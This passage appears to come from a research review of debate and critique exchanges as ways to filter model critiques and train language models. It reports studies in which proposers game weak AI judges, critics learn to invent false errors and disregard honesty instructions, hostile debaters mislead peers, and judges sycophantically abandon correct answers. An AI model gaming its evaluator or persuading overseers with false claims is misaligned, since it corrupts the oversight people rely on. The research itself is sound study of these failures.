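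The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, both as a proposer that wrote a solution and as a critic that responded to one. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge. It read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge stayed the same throughout training, and the rewards did not depend on the correct answers.

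The critique here is "this answer is wrong", and the critic argues for it. In the main version of the experiment, the proposer could not reply.

To follow the judge's performance, the researchers calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth. Their formula is equivalent to

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{C\,W}{A\,R}}$$

where $t$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. $C$ and $W$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and $A$ and $R$ are the numbers the judge accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

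Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily during training. The proposer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy first improved and then declined. The judge's written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of declining. These were the highest accuracies on problems outside the training set:

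| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers consider the stability more important than this gain, because without correct answers to check against, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. They treat several answers to the same problem as independent in their statistics, which overstates how certain the gain is.

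These results required a limit on the length of the critic's text. In preliminary experiments without one, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge took length as a sign of quality. The model could solve somewhat under two thirds of the problems when training began, so the critic must have won against many correct answers.

The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and found similar peak accuracy with each. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate again. The limit applied only to the text that the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Such a limit weakens advocates of valid critiques as well as invalid ones, and the study doesn't measure how many valid critiques were lost because of it.

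Telling the critic to be honest did not help. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that mattered, while another told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but the reward for winning overrode the request for honesty, and by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way under both sets of instructions.

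In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. A valid critique can therefore fail to persuade the judge even when the critic can identify it as valid.

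Persuasive habits also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems, while the model that learned from the judge lost less of its ability to earn rewards. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, an advocate that has learned to exploit a judge on one batch of papers would probably succeed on the next batch too.

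### Better answers from worse critiques

The researchers accept that the critic may argue for something false. Their accompanying post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest case against a solution whether or not the solution is correct. The critic may even lie, because developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They care whether that answer improves.

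A judge swayed by a forceful critic can still provide a useful training signal but be a poor filter for critiques, as an invented example shows. Suppose the critic makes the judge reject most answers, so that it accepts only 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Correct answers still earn three times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training favours them. Now suppose the same verdicts are used to filter the critique "this answer is wrong" for 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong. The judge upholds 27 of the 30 valid critiques, but also 49 of the 70 invalid ones. Only 36% of the upheld critiques are valid, barely more than the 30% without a filter.

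Training also combines a very large number of verdicts, so it can tolerate many individual errors as long as the verdicts are informative on average. Someone who uses a filter has to act on each critique separately. If the critiques are themselves the product, a false critique that wins the exchange is the kind of error the filter was supposed to remove.

One of the DeepMind experiments comes close to the invented case. The researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The proposer soon began solving the problem instead, apparently because that was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge accepted them often enough to make its verdicts worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's peak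 accuracy was about the same.

In a concurrent study that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses, Wells and colleagues found the same combination of better answers and worse verdicts. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics and used a smaller Llama model as the judge. In the four-turn version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. The judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to criticise every solution harshly, even correct ones. The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, its verdicts also got worse, but more slowly.

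The critic in this study also learned to save its attack for the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues suggest two remedies, which they had not yet tested. The critic could lose points whenever the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, or both sides could write their final statements at the same time. The first remedy is more important for a critique filter because it makes the critic's reward depend on whether its critique is valid. But someone still has to decide whether the proposer has shown that the critique is spurious, and a judge that the critic can fool may get that wrong too.

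Training with a critic reduced judge hacking overall in the DeepMind study but made it worse in Wells and colleagues' study. The DeepMind researchers point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and believe this is why that team restricted the model's reasoning. The DeepMind study also used harder problems, more capable models and word limits. Wells and colleagues based their main plots on a single run of each version, so we can't tell which of these differences matters. In both studies, however, a critic rewarded for winning learned to make false critiques.

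### Choosing the most damaging critique

A developer can also put pressure on a judge without training anything, by generating many critiques and passing on the one that the judge finds most convincing. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), as a cheap approximation to training. "Best of $n$" means drawing $n$ texts from a pool and keeping the one with the best score. If the pool contains $N$ texts, the chance of keeping the one that ranks $i$-th from the bottom is

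$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n$$

In a pool of 50, the top text has a 2% chance of being selected when $n = 1$ and an 18% chance when $n = 10$. The best score for a solution is the judge's highest estimate of the probability that the solution is correct, while the best score for a critique is the lowest, because the critic wants the judge to reject the solution.

Arcadia's main experiments used 28 questions: programming problems, formal proofs and puzzles with coloured grids. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. As critic, it was instructed not to concede. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

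When the judge saw only the solutions to the programming problems, selecting the ones it liked best raised its approval but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy, and it also helped with the formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia let the proposer think for as long as a whole debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on proofs.

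Replacing an ordinary critique with the most damaging of ten made essentially no difference to accuracy in any of the three areas, though Arcadia had too few questions to rule out a small benefit or harm. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques had a large effect, while favouring the most damaging ones had very little, except on programs when the proposer could reply. These results give developers little reason to select critiques by how strongly they sway the judge.

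The DeepMind researchers reached a different conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary experiments, a proposer trained against an unchanging critic did no better than one trained without a critic. The results may differ because a proposer could learn over many training steps what satisfies an unchanging critic, whereas Arcadia only chose among solutions that an ordinary model had already written.

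Choosing a more damaging critique helped on five of the ten programming problems. Arcadia found that the stronger critiques on those problems were better at calculating a counterexample. Choosing a more damaging critique made the results worse on one problem, where even the best critics could not find a counterexample. The judge can therefore reward a critic for finding a counterexample, but if critics cannot find one, selection may favour whatever else convinces the judge.

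Even a counterexample can convince the judge for a partly wrong reason. In one of Arcadia's examples, a program used a formula to calculate the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a network. If the walker starts in the middle of a line of three points, its first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes 4 more steps on average. The correct answer is therefore 5, but the formula gives 6.

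One critique also calculated 6, concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another critique claimed that the correct answer was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Arcadia calls the second critique a successful counterexample. The critique is right that the program fails in this case, but its own calculation is also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word and wrote out no check of its own. A critic that attacked a correct program with equal confidence might be just as convincing.

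A critic's false claims can also hurt its valid critique. To save money, Arcadia switched off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic had to look for errors while it was writing. It often named several supposed flaws and took them back before it found a real one. Arcadia remarks that the earlier false claims will by then have made the judge very suspicious. The post doesn't measure this effect, and in the random walker example the critic still convinced the judge with its third case after the first two failed. If the effect is common, it should help to let the critic reason privately first and to judge each critique separately, so that a false complaint can't discredit a true one in the same review.

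### Correct verdicts given up under rebuttal

A challenger can defeat a valid critique by talking the judge out of a correct verdict. Chatbots are prone to this because they tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked whether a model gives up a correct answer more easily when someone contradicts it in conversation than when it compares two answers as a judge.

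They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and everyday knowledge, and matched each answer with a different one from another model. In about half of the pairs the first model was right, and in the others the second was. In the conversational version, the second answer arrived as a user's next message. In the judging version, the model saw its own answer and the other one side by side, and picked the more accurate. The table shows how often the models switched to the other answer, averaged over all eight:

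| How the model saw the other answer | Switched when it had been right | Switched when it had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 31% | 56% |
| Next message, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Next message, answer only, in neutral words | 16% | 32% |
| Next message, "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% |

With the same reasoning on both sides, the models gave up 45% of their correct answers in conversation and 31% when judging. Only GPT-4o mini switched more often as a judge. Detailed reasoning made both correct and incorrect rebuttals more convincing. Reasoning quality also mattered, since another model rated the successful rebuttals somewhat better than the answers they replaced. But the most effective rebuttal was a short, informal assertion with no reasoning.

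We can read these figures as the results of a filter in which an answer survives if the model does not switch. Half of all the answers were correct to begin with. If models that did not adopt the other answer kept their own, about 61% of the answers that survived the side-by-side comparison were correct, compared with about 77% of those that survived the blunt assertion. Surviving the blunt assertion was therefore stronger evidence that an answer was correct, although the assertion contained no argument. But the assertion also removed three quarters of the correct answers, so a judge that gives in easily can have good precision and very poor recall.

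Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the disagreement as a new evaluation in a fresh session. A filter can do this by giving the critique and the rebuttal together to a model that has not yet given a verdict. The gain is limited, since the models still abandoned almost a third of their correct answers in the judging version. The questions also had fixed answer options. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may abandon fewer correct answers.

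Giving in does more harm when most of the first verdicts are right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* challenged four systems on their answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. The first column is calculated from the study's other counts:

| System | Correct at first | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Correct at the end |
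|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 205 | 43 | 10 | 172 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 192 | 38 | 17 | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 41 | 18 | 143 |
| Sider Fusion | 142 | 27 | 25 | 140 |

When challenged, Gemini corrected 10 of its 32 wrong answers (31%) and abandoned 43 of its 205 correct ones (21%). A challenge was more likely to fix a wrong answer than to overturn a correct one, but Gemini started with far more correct answers, so its accuracy fell from 86% to 73%. Likewise, if most of the candidates in a critique filter are already valid, a challenger that objects to everything may remove more valid critiques than invalid ones.

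Models also give up correct answers when the objection comes from another model. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that models in a debate often switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading each other's reasoning, and that accuracy could fall even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, but Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as the reason it changed its own. Grok was among the least accurate of the three, so a side's refusal to concede is poor evidence that it is right.

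In these ordinary disagreements, no model was trying to deceive. In *When collaboration fails* (2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues drop the assumption that all participants argue honestly. They report that neither more participants, more rounds, nor simple defensive instructions reliably protected a debate against a persuasive adversary. A developer therefore can't expect to solve the problem by telling the judge to be careful.

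Some false rejections happen because the reviewers lack evidence, not because the judge gives in. The lcms2 flaw, for example, might still have been rejected after a fresh comparison of the same arguments, because the reviewers didn't know about the smaller input that a later search found.

### How easily people are persuaded

Many filters leave the final decision to a person, who may also be easy to persuade. An earlier paper, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that the model had a clear advantage over human debaters only when it had personal information about its opponent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against stronger opponents. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated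 their agreement again.

AI systems moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than an unrelated conversation did. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved them by about 8 points. After practising against the AI and studying what it would have said, the debaters moved ratings by about 10 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

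The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people felt that they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. These are only associations, since the researchers did not vary accuracy by itself, but there is no sign in them that people noticed which claims were false.

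A limit on length and speed would therefore reduce an AI advocate's influence over a human judge, as it did with the judge in the DeepMind study. But it restricts true claims as well as false ones. The judge has fewer claims to check, which helps only if the judge or a program checks them.

The AI's influence also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again after five to ten months. This does little to help a filter, because the judge decides right after reading the exchange.

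Hackenburg and colleagues' study measured opinions about policy, for which there was no correct verdict, and nobody in the conversation contradicted the AI. Its results therefore apply more directly to someone who reads a single advocate, such as a software maintainer who receives a long, fluent vulnerability report with no rebuttal, than to someone who judges an exchange. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate (consultancy), though they had verified quotations to help them.

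## Do more rounds or different models make survival more informative?

A developer can put the critiques that survive one exchange through a second to remove more of the invalid ones. The filter in the earlier example keeps 80% of valid critiques and 20% of invalid ones, so 24 of 30 valid candidates and 14 of 70 invalid ones survive. If a second pass has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it leaves about 19 valid critiques and 3 invalid ones. Precision rises from 63% to 87%, while recall falls from 80% to 64%.

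If the second pass makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it keeps the same 38 critiques and precision stays at 63%. Real filters probably fall between this case and full independence. If the second pass repeats the first verdict half the time and is otherwise independent, about 22 valid and 8 invalid critiques survive, a precision of 72%.

The second pass multiplies the odds again, by $a_2/b_2$, where $a_2$ is the chance that a valid critique survives the second pass after surviving the first, and $b_2$ is the same chance for an invalid one. This ratio is 4 with independent errors, 1.5 in the intermediate case and 1 with identical errors. A filter that works well on unfiltered critiques may therefore add little as a second pass, so its effect there must be measured on critiques that survived the first.

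### How often models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one from the AI company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford University's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong, since two good models will agree on many questions by being right.

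When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On the Hugging Face data, the figures were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the rate is about 74%. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. The pattern also appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

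So a challenger from a different developer may make the same mistakes, and the problem may grow as models improve. But part of the pattern could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, good models that all choose the right answer will be counted as sharing an error.

These percentages also can't be used directly in the calculation above. A judge in a filter has only two verdicts, so two judges who are both wrong about a critique always agree. The calculation depends on how often they are wrong about the same critiques. Two other studies come closer to measuring this. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least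 one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but erred independently, a majority of them would be right about 95% of the time.

Models with different training can still fail on the same questions, because some questions mislead almost everyone. Whether or not the judges were trained similarly, an invalid critique that has fooled one judge is more likely than other invalid critiques to fool the next.

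### What unanimity can show

Shared errors limit how much evidence a unanimous panel provides. Suppose 5% of invalid critiques rest on a false assumption that all the judges share, as the reviewers did in the OpenSSL case. A panel of any size will unanimously uphold at least those critiques. Unanimous approval can therefore multiply the odds that a critique is valid by at most 20, whereas unanimous approval from ten independent judges with the error rates above would multiply them by about a million. If only 5% of the candidate critiques are valid, a unanimously approved one has at best about a 50% chance of being valid.

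Unanimous rejection is limited in the same way. If 5% of valid critiques look wrong to every judge, perhaps because no judge has the input that triggers the bug, a unanimous rejection can lower the odds that a critique is valid by a factor of at most 20. Adding judges of the same kind changes neither limit.

Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers as wrong wherever its own were wrong. In a filter, such a judge would tend to keep a similar advocate's mistakes and reject a stronger advocate's correct points.

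### Fresh sessions

A simpler way to seek independence is to start a new session with the same model. *Cross-Context Review* reports an advantage for this over an ordinary review in the same session, but the advantage is not statistically significant. The study also made two other comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, planted five errors in each, and reviewed each one three times under four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The effect size in the table (Cohen's $d$) is the average advantage of the fresh session in the first run, divided by the standard deviation of that advantage across the 30 works. The last column uses scores averaged over all usable runs.

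| Review | F1, first run | Effect size | F1, all usable runs | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | | 28.6% | |
| Same session | 25.7% | 0.52 | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% | 0.57 | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Second review in the same session | 18.7% | 0.72 | 21.7% | 0.004 |

All three differences were significant in the first run, but only the last remained significant over all the runs. So a model seems to do better when it reviews a work again in a fresh session. This comparison is flawed, though, because the fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews in Korean, while the scoring program searched for words from Korean descriptions of the errors. The scoring may have hidden some of the fresh session's advantage, but the model may also review better in English, which would exaggerate that advantage.

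### Additional rounds

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 works to test whether a second round improves a fresh-session review. In the fullest version, the reviewer asked questions about the work and a separate session answered them as the work's author. A new reviewer session then read the exchange and looked for further errors. In another version, the second reviewer started from scratch. The study had 300 trials, all with Claude Opus 4.6, and this time nearly all the output was in Korean.

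| Review | Planted errors found | False findings per work | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 53% | 5.2 | 0.376 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 61% | 8.5 | 0.303 |
| Second round from scratch | 62% | 9.7 | 0.263 |

The effect sizes compared with one round were −0.59 and −0.97. (The scores are higher than in the previous table because Song changed the program that matches findings to planted errors.) With questions and answers, the second round added about nine false findings for every additional planted error it found. Song suggests that once the easy errors have been found, a reviewer that has to find new ones starts inventing them. Some of the findings counted as false may describe real faults that nobody planted, although Song reports checking 20 borderline cases by hand and finding them all false.

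This result is evidence against searching twice, but it doesn't show whether filtering twice would help. Every two-round version added the second round's findings to the first's, so a false finding from the first round could never be removed. The closest thing to a second filter in the study was a vote that accepted a finding only if at least two of three separate one-round reviews reported it. Its F1 was 0.393, compared with 0.376 for a single review. Song doesn't test that difference for significance or report the vote's precision, and the same model produced all three reviews.

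The questions and answers also distracted the reviewer. In one pilot trial, three of the four new findings criticised the author's answers instead of the work. Song then told the reviewer to use the answers only as background, but this lowered false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per work. An advocate in an exchange could similarly attack the challenger's wording, and the judge may then rule on a point unrelated to the critique. Rebuttals did not improve the judge's verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments either, so there is little evidence so far that longer exchanges between untrained models filter critiques better.

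### A reviewer from another developer

In the later study of second models, Song had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the same works. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57% of the planted errors, significantly more than the 43% found by two fresh Claude reviews (p = 0.006). But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, and the mixed pair's advantage over them was not significant. So the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of these works rather than from mixing models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58%.

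Two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62% of their findings, while a Claude review and one by another developer's model shared only 37 to 46%. The different models' findings were still far from independent. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, compared with the roughly 24 expected if their findings were independent, partly because some errors are easier to find than others.

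A filter depends more on whether two models accept the same invalid critiques, which these figures don't show. They do show that a different model makes its own mistakes. A keyword search attributed 187 of the non-Claude reviewers' 1,995 false findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. A judge with such a gap could uphold an invalid critique that a judge from the same family as the work's author would recognise as wrong.

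A weak second model helped least. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three models, had an F1 score of 24.0% when it saw the original request and 27.0% when it did not, compared with 28.6% for a fresh Claude review.

### Debates that lower accuracy

So far the reviewers have mostly worked separately. In the experiments of *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap*, three models answered a question, read each other's answers, revised their own over two rounds and then voted. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in various combinations. Each group answered five samples of 100 questions from each of three tests. The table shows results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, where GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%:

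| Group | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Mistral | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| One of each | 57.8% | 63.4% |

All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions after discussion, while six of the ten did better on school mathematics. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the larger losses exceed it.

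Discussion made the group with one of each model more accurate, but the group still scored 19 points below GPT-4o mini alone, because the two weaker models lowered its accuracy by more than discussion raised it. When one Mistral model joined two GPT-4o minis, a plain vote was as accurate as GPT-4o mini alone, because the two stronger models could outvote the Mistral model.

Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model agreed with it. Telling them they would earn a payoff for every correct answer did not help. Judges on a panel should therefore record their verdicts before seeing each other's, or the votes will partly measure conformity. The models were small and are now old, so current ones may hold on to correct answers better.

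### Honest and hostile newcomers

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested what happens if a model from another family joins a debate and turns out to be hostile. Three models answered a mathematics problem and revised their answers four times. In some groups, a newcomer from another family replaced one of three identical models. An honest newcomer tried to solve the problem, while a hostile one had instructions to argue for a plausible wrong answer. These are the original models' final accuracies, leaving out the newcomer's own answers:

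| Original models | Problems | No newcomer | Honest newcomer | Hostile newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Competition | 42% | 71% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | Competition | 75% | 81% | 75% |
| Llama 1B | School | 40% | 44% | 33% |

The hostile newcomer halved the larger Llama model's accuracy but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. The honest newcomer on the competition problems was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It was probably much better at mathematics than the Llama model, whose accuracy rose from 44% to 70% after seeing its answers once. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a different model family from that of a better model.

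Nilayam and colleagues mainly report what share of the changed answers were wrong after the first revision. For the larger Llama model, this share was 89% without a newcomer, 35% with an honest one and 90% with a hostile one. This measure understates the harm from the hostile newcomer because it ignores how often answers changed. The Llama models changed their answers 12% of the time without a newcomer and 44% of the time with a hostile one, so changes to a wrong answer rose from 11% to 40% of all cases.

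The choice of measure also affects the advice. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely a newcomer would have to be hostile before adding it does more harm than good on average. If the newcomer improves a score by $g$ when honest and lowers it by $h$ when hostile, the break-even probability is

$$q^* = \frac{g}{g+h}$$

The second column gives their results, based on the share of changed answers that were wrong. The third applies the same formula to the final accuracies:

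| Original models | Break-even by changed answers | Break-even by final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B | 77% | 34% |

Adding the newcomer to the smallest models improves final accuracy only if it is hostile less than about a third of the time. Few developers would knowingly use a hostile model as a judge, but a model that is confidently wrong by mistake might have a similar effect. In another test with GPT-4.1, a bare wrong answer did about as much damage as one with an elaborate false derivation.

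Nilayam and colleagues also argue that an honest newcomer protects a group that already contains a hostile member. They started with two honest Llama models and a hostile one, then replaced one of the honest models with gpt-oss-120b. The share of problems that both honest members solved at first but at least one got wrong by the end fell from 31% to 6%. However, the 6% counts gpt-oss-120b as one of the two honest members, so part of the improvement may only reflect that a stronger model keeps its own correct answers more often.

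### Which forms of independence have experiments separated?

A second pass can differ from the first in its context, its model family, its role or the evidence available to it. Experiments have tried to vary each of these, but usually changed something else as well:

| Form of independence | Comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Fresh session or same session (Song) | Whether the reviewer saw the original request, and the language of the review |
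| Family | GPT-5.4 or Claude (Song), gpt-oss-120b or a third Llama (Nilayam and colleagues) | The reviewer's ability |
| Role | VulTrial with or without a challenger | The number of model calls |
| Evidence | Rebuttals with or without related literature (Khatri and Patwardhan) | Nothing obvious, but the test covered only four papers |

The role comparison is one of the better controlled, because the same model filled every role. The evidence comparison covers only a weak form of evidence, a list of related papers, which counts for much less than a test result that contradicts a critique. Song also tested the effect of the original request alone, by giving it to or withholding it from the same reviewer. Withholding it changed F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, too little to conclude anything without a significance test.

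Agarwal's method for finding software defects uses all four forms, and its most striking correction combined two of them: a fresh model instance reviewed the critique and also ran the program. We can't tell from that case whether the fresh instance would have found the mistake without running the program, or whether the original reviewers would have found it if they had run the same test. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving the surviving critiques to both original and fresh reviewers, with and without the test result, and measuring $a_2$ and $b_2$ for each combination.

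## Does an exchange filter better than simpler methods?

An exchange takes several model calls per critique, and a developer could spend the same money on other filters. One well-prompted model could check the critique alone, or several could vote on it. A filter could also reject any critique that a few judges object to, use a model trained to score validity, or test the critique directly. An exchange is worth its cost only if it filters better than these methods at the same price.

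### D3

One of the most favourable results for exchanges comes from Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*. Their system, D3, compares two answers to a question and picks the better one. Models argue for each answer. The paper calls them advocates, but they defend answers and not critiques, so "defenders" is the clearer name here. D3 has two versions:

- **Parallel (MORE):** three defenders per answer write at the same time, the system merges their arguments into one defence, and a judge scores both defences once.
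- **Several rounds (SAMRE):** each answer has one defender. After every round the judge scores both sides and gives feedback, and the defenders revise their arguments. The exchange stops when the gap between the scores is stable, when it has used up its budget, or after five rounds.

In both versions, five jurors then read the transcript and vote. All five are GPT-4 Turbo, with personas such as a retired ethics professor or a business owner.

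The table shows how often each system agreed with human judgements on three benchmarks. The last column gives the average number of tokens (short pieces of words) per comparison on MT-Bench. ChatEval is an earlier system in which several personas discuss the answers, and PandaLM is a model trained on human preferences.

| System | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
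| PandaLM | 75.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% | 1,100 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, parallel | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

The stopping rule ended 58% of the multi-round debates by the second round and used 40% fewer tokens than five fixed rounds. Forcing debates to continue changed only 6% of verdicts.

The jury may explain most of D3's lead. On MT-Bench, the parallel version scored 72.5% with one juror and no persona, 81.3% with five jurors and no personas, and 85.1% with five personas. The single judge also scored 72.5%. Either the debate added nothing when only one juror read it, or the one-juror figure is the single judge's result without a debate. In the second case, Harrasse and colleagues never show how five jurors would score without a debate. They say in the abstract that their experiments isolate the contribution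 of debate, but neither reading supports this.

There is no comparison between D3 and a majority vote among several copies of the single judge. Five readings would use about 4,250 tokens, fewer than the multi-round version. If each reading were right 72.5% of the time and erred independently, a majority of the five would be right 87% of the time, slightly more often than D3. Copies of one model share many errors, so a real vote would be less accurate, but we don't know by how much.

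The parallel version may also use more tokens than the table suggests. Five jurors each read the whole debate, yet the reported total is lower than for five readings by the single judge, so the count probably leaves out some of the text they read. For the multi-round version, the paper's text gives a cost 4.65 times that of a single judge, but the token counts give 5.5 times.

Personas would probably help less in a critique filter. They added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but only 0.5 on coding, mathematics and factual questions, and checking whether a claimed fault exists is more like the second group.

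Harrasse and colleagues also claim to prove that taking the best of several defences widens the expected gap between a good answer's score and a bad one's, but the theorem is false as stated. Suppose a judge gives each defence either full marks or none, and a defence gets full marks 80% of the time for the better answer and 50% of the time for the worse one. With three defenders each, the chance that at least one gets full marks is 99.2% for the better answer and 87.5% for the worse one, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 12. A filter that lets each side submit its most convincing argument can therefore help the weaker side more than the stronger one.

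### Burleigh's test of the multi-round method

D3's single judge may also be weaker than it needs to be. In *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method*, Burleigh (2025) examined an earlier version of the D3 paper, which had reported a gain of 6 to 8% over a single judge. Burleigh objected that the judge's prompt left the model to add up its own scores, did not clearly separate the inputs, and did not make clear whether to reason before scoring. The prompt also describes the task as scoring a debate and asks how well each answer deals with its opponent's points, although the judge sees no debate.

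Burleigh wrote a better prompt and ran both methods on 500 pairs of MT-Bench conversations, using GPT-4o mini. The single judge scored 0.364 and the multi-round method 0.215 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human judgements and 0 is chance.

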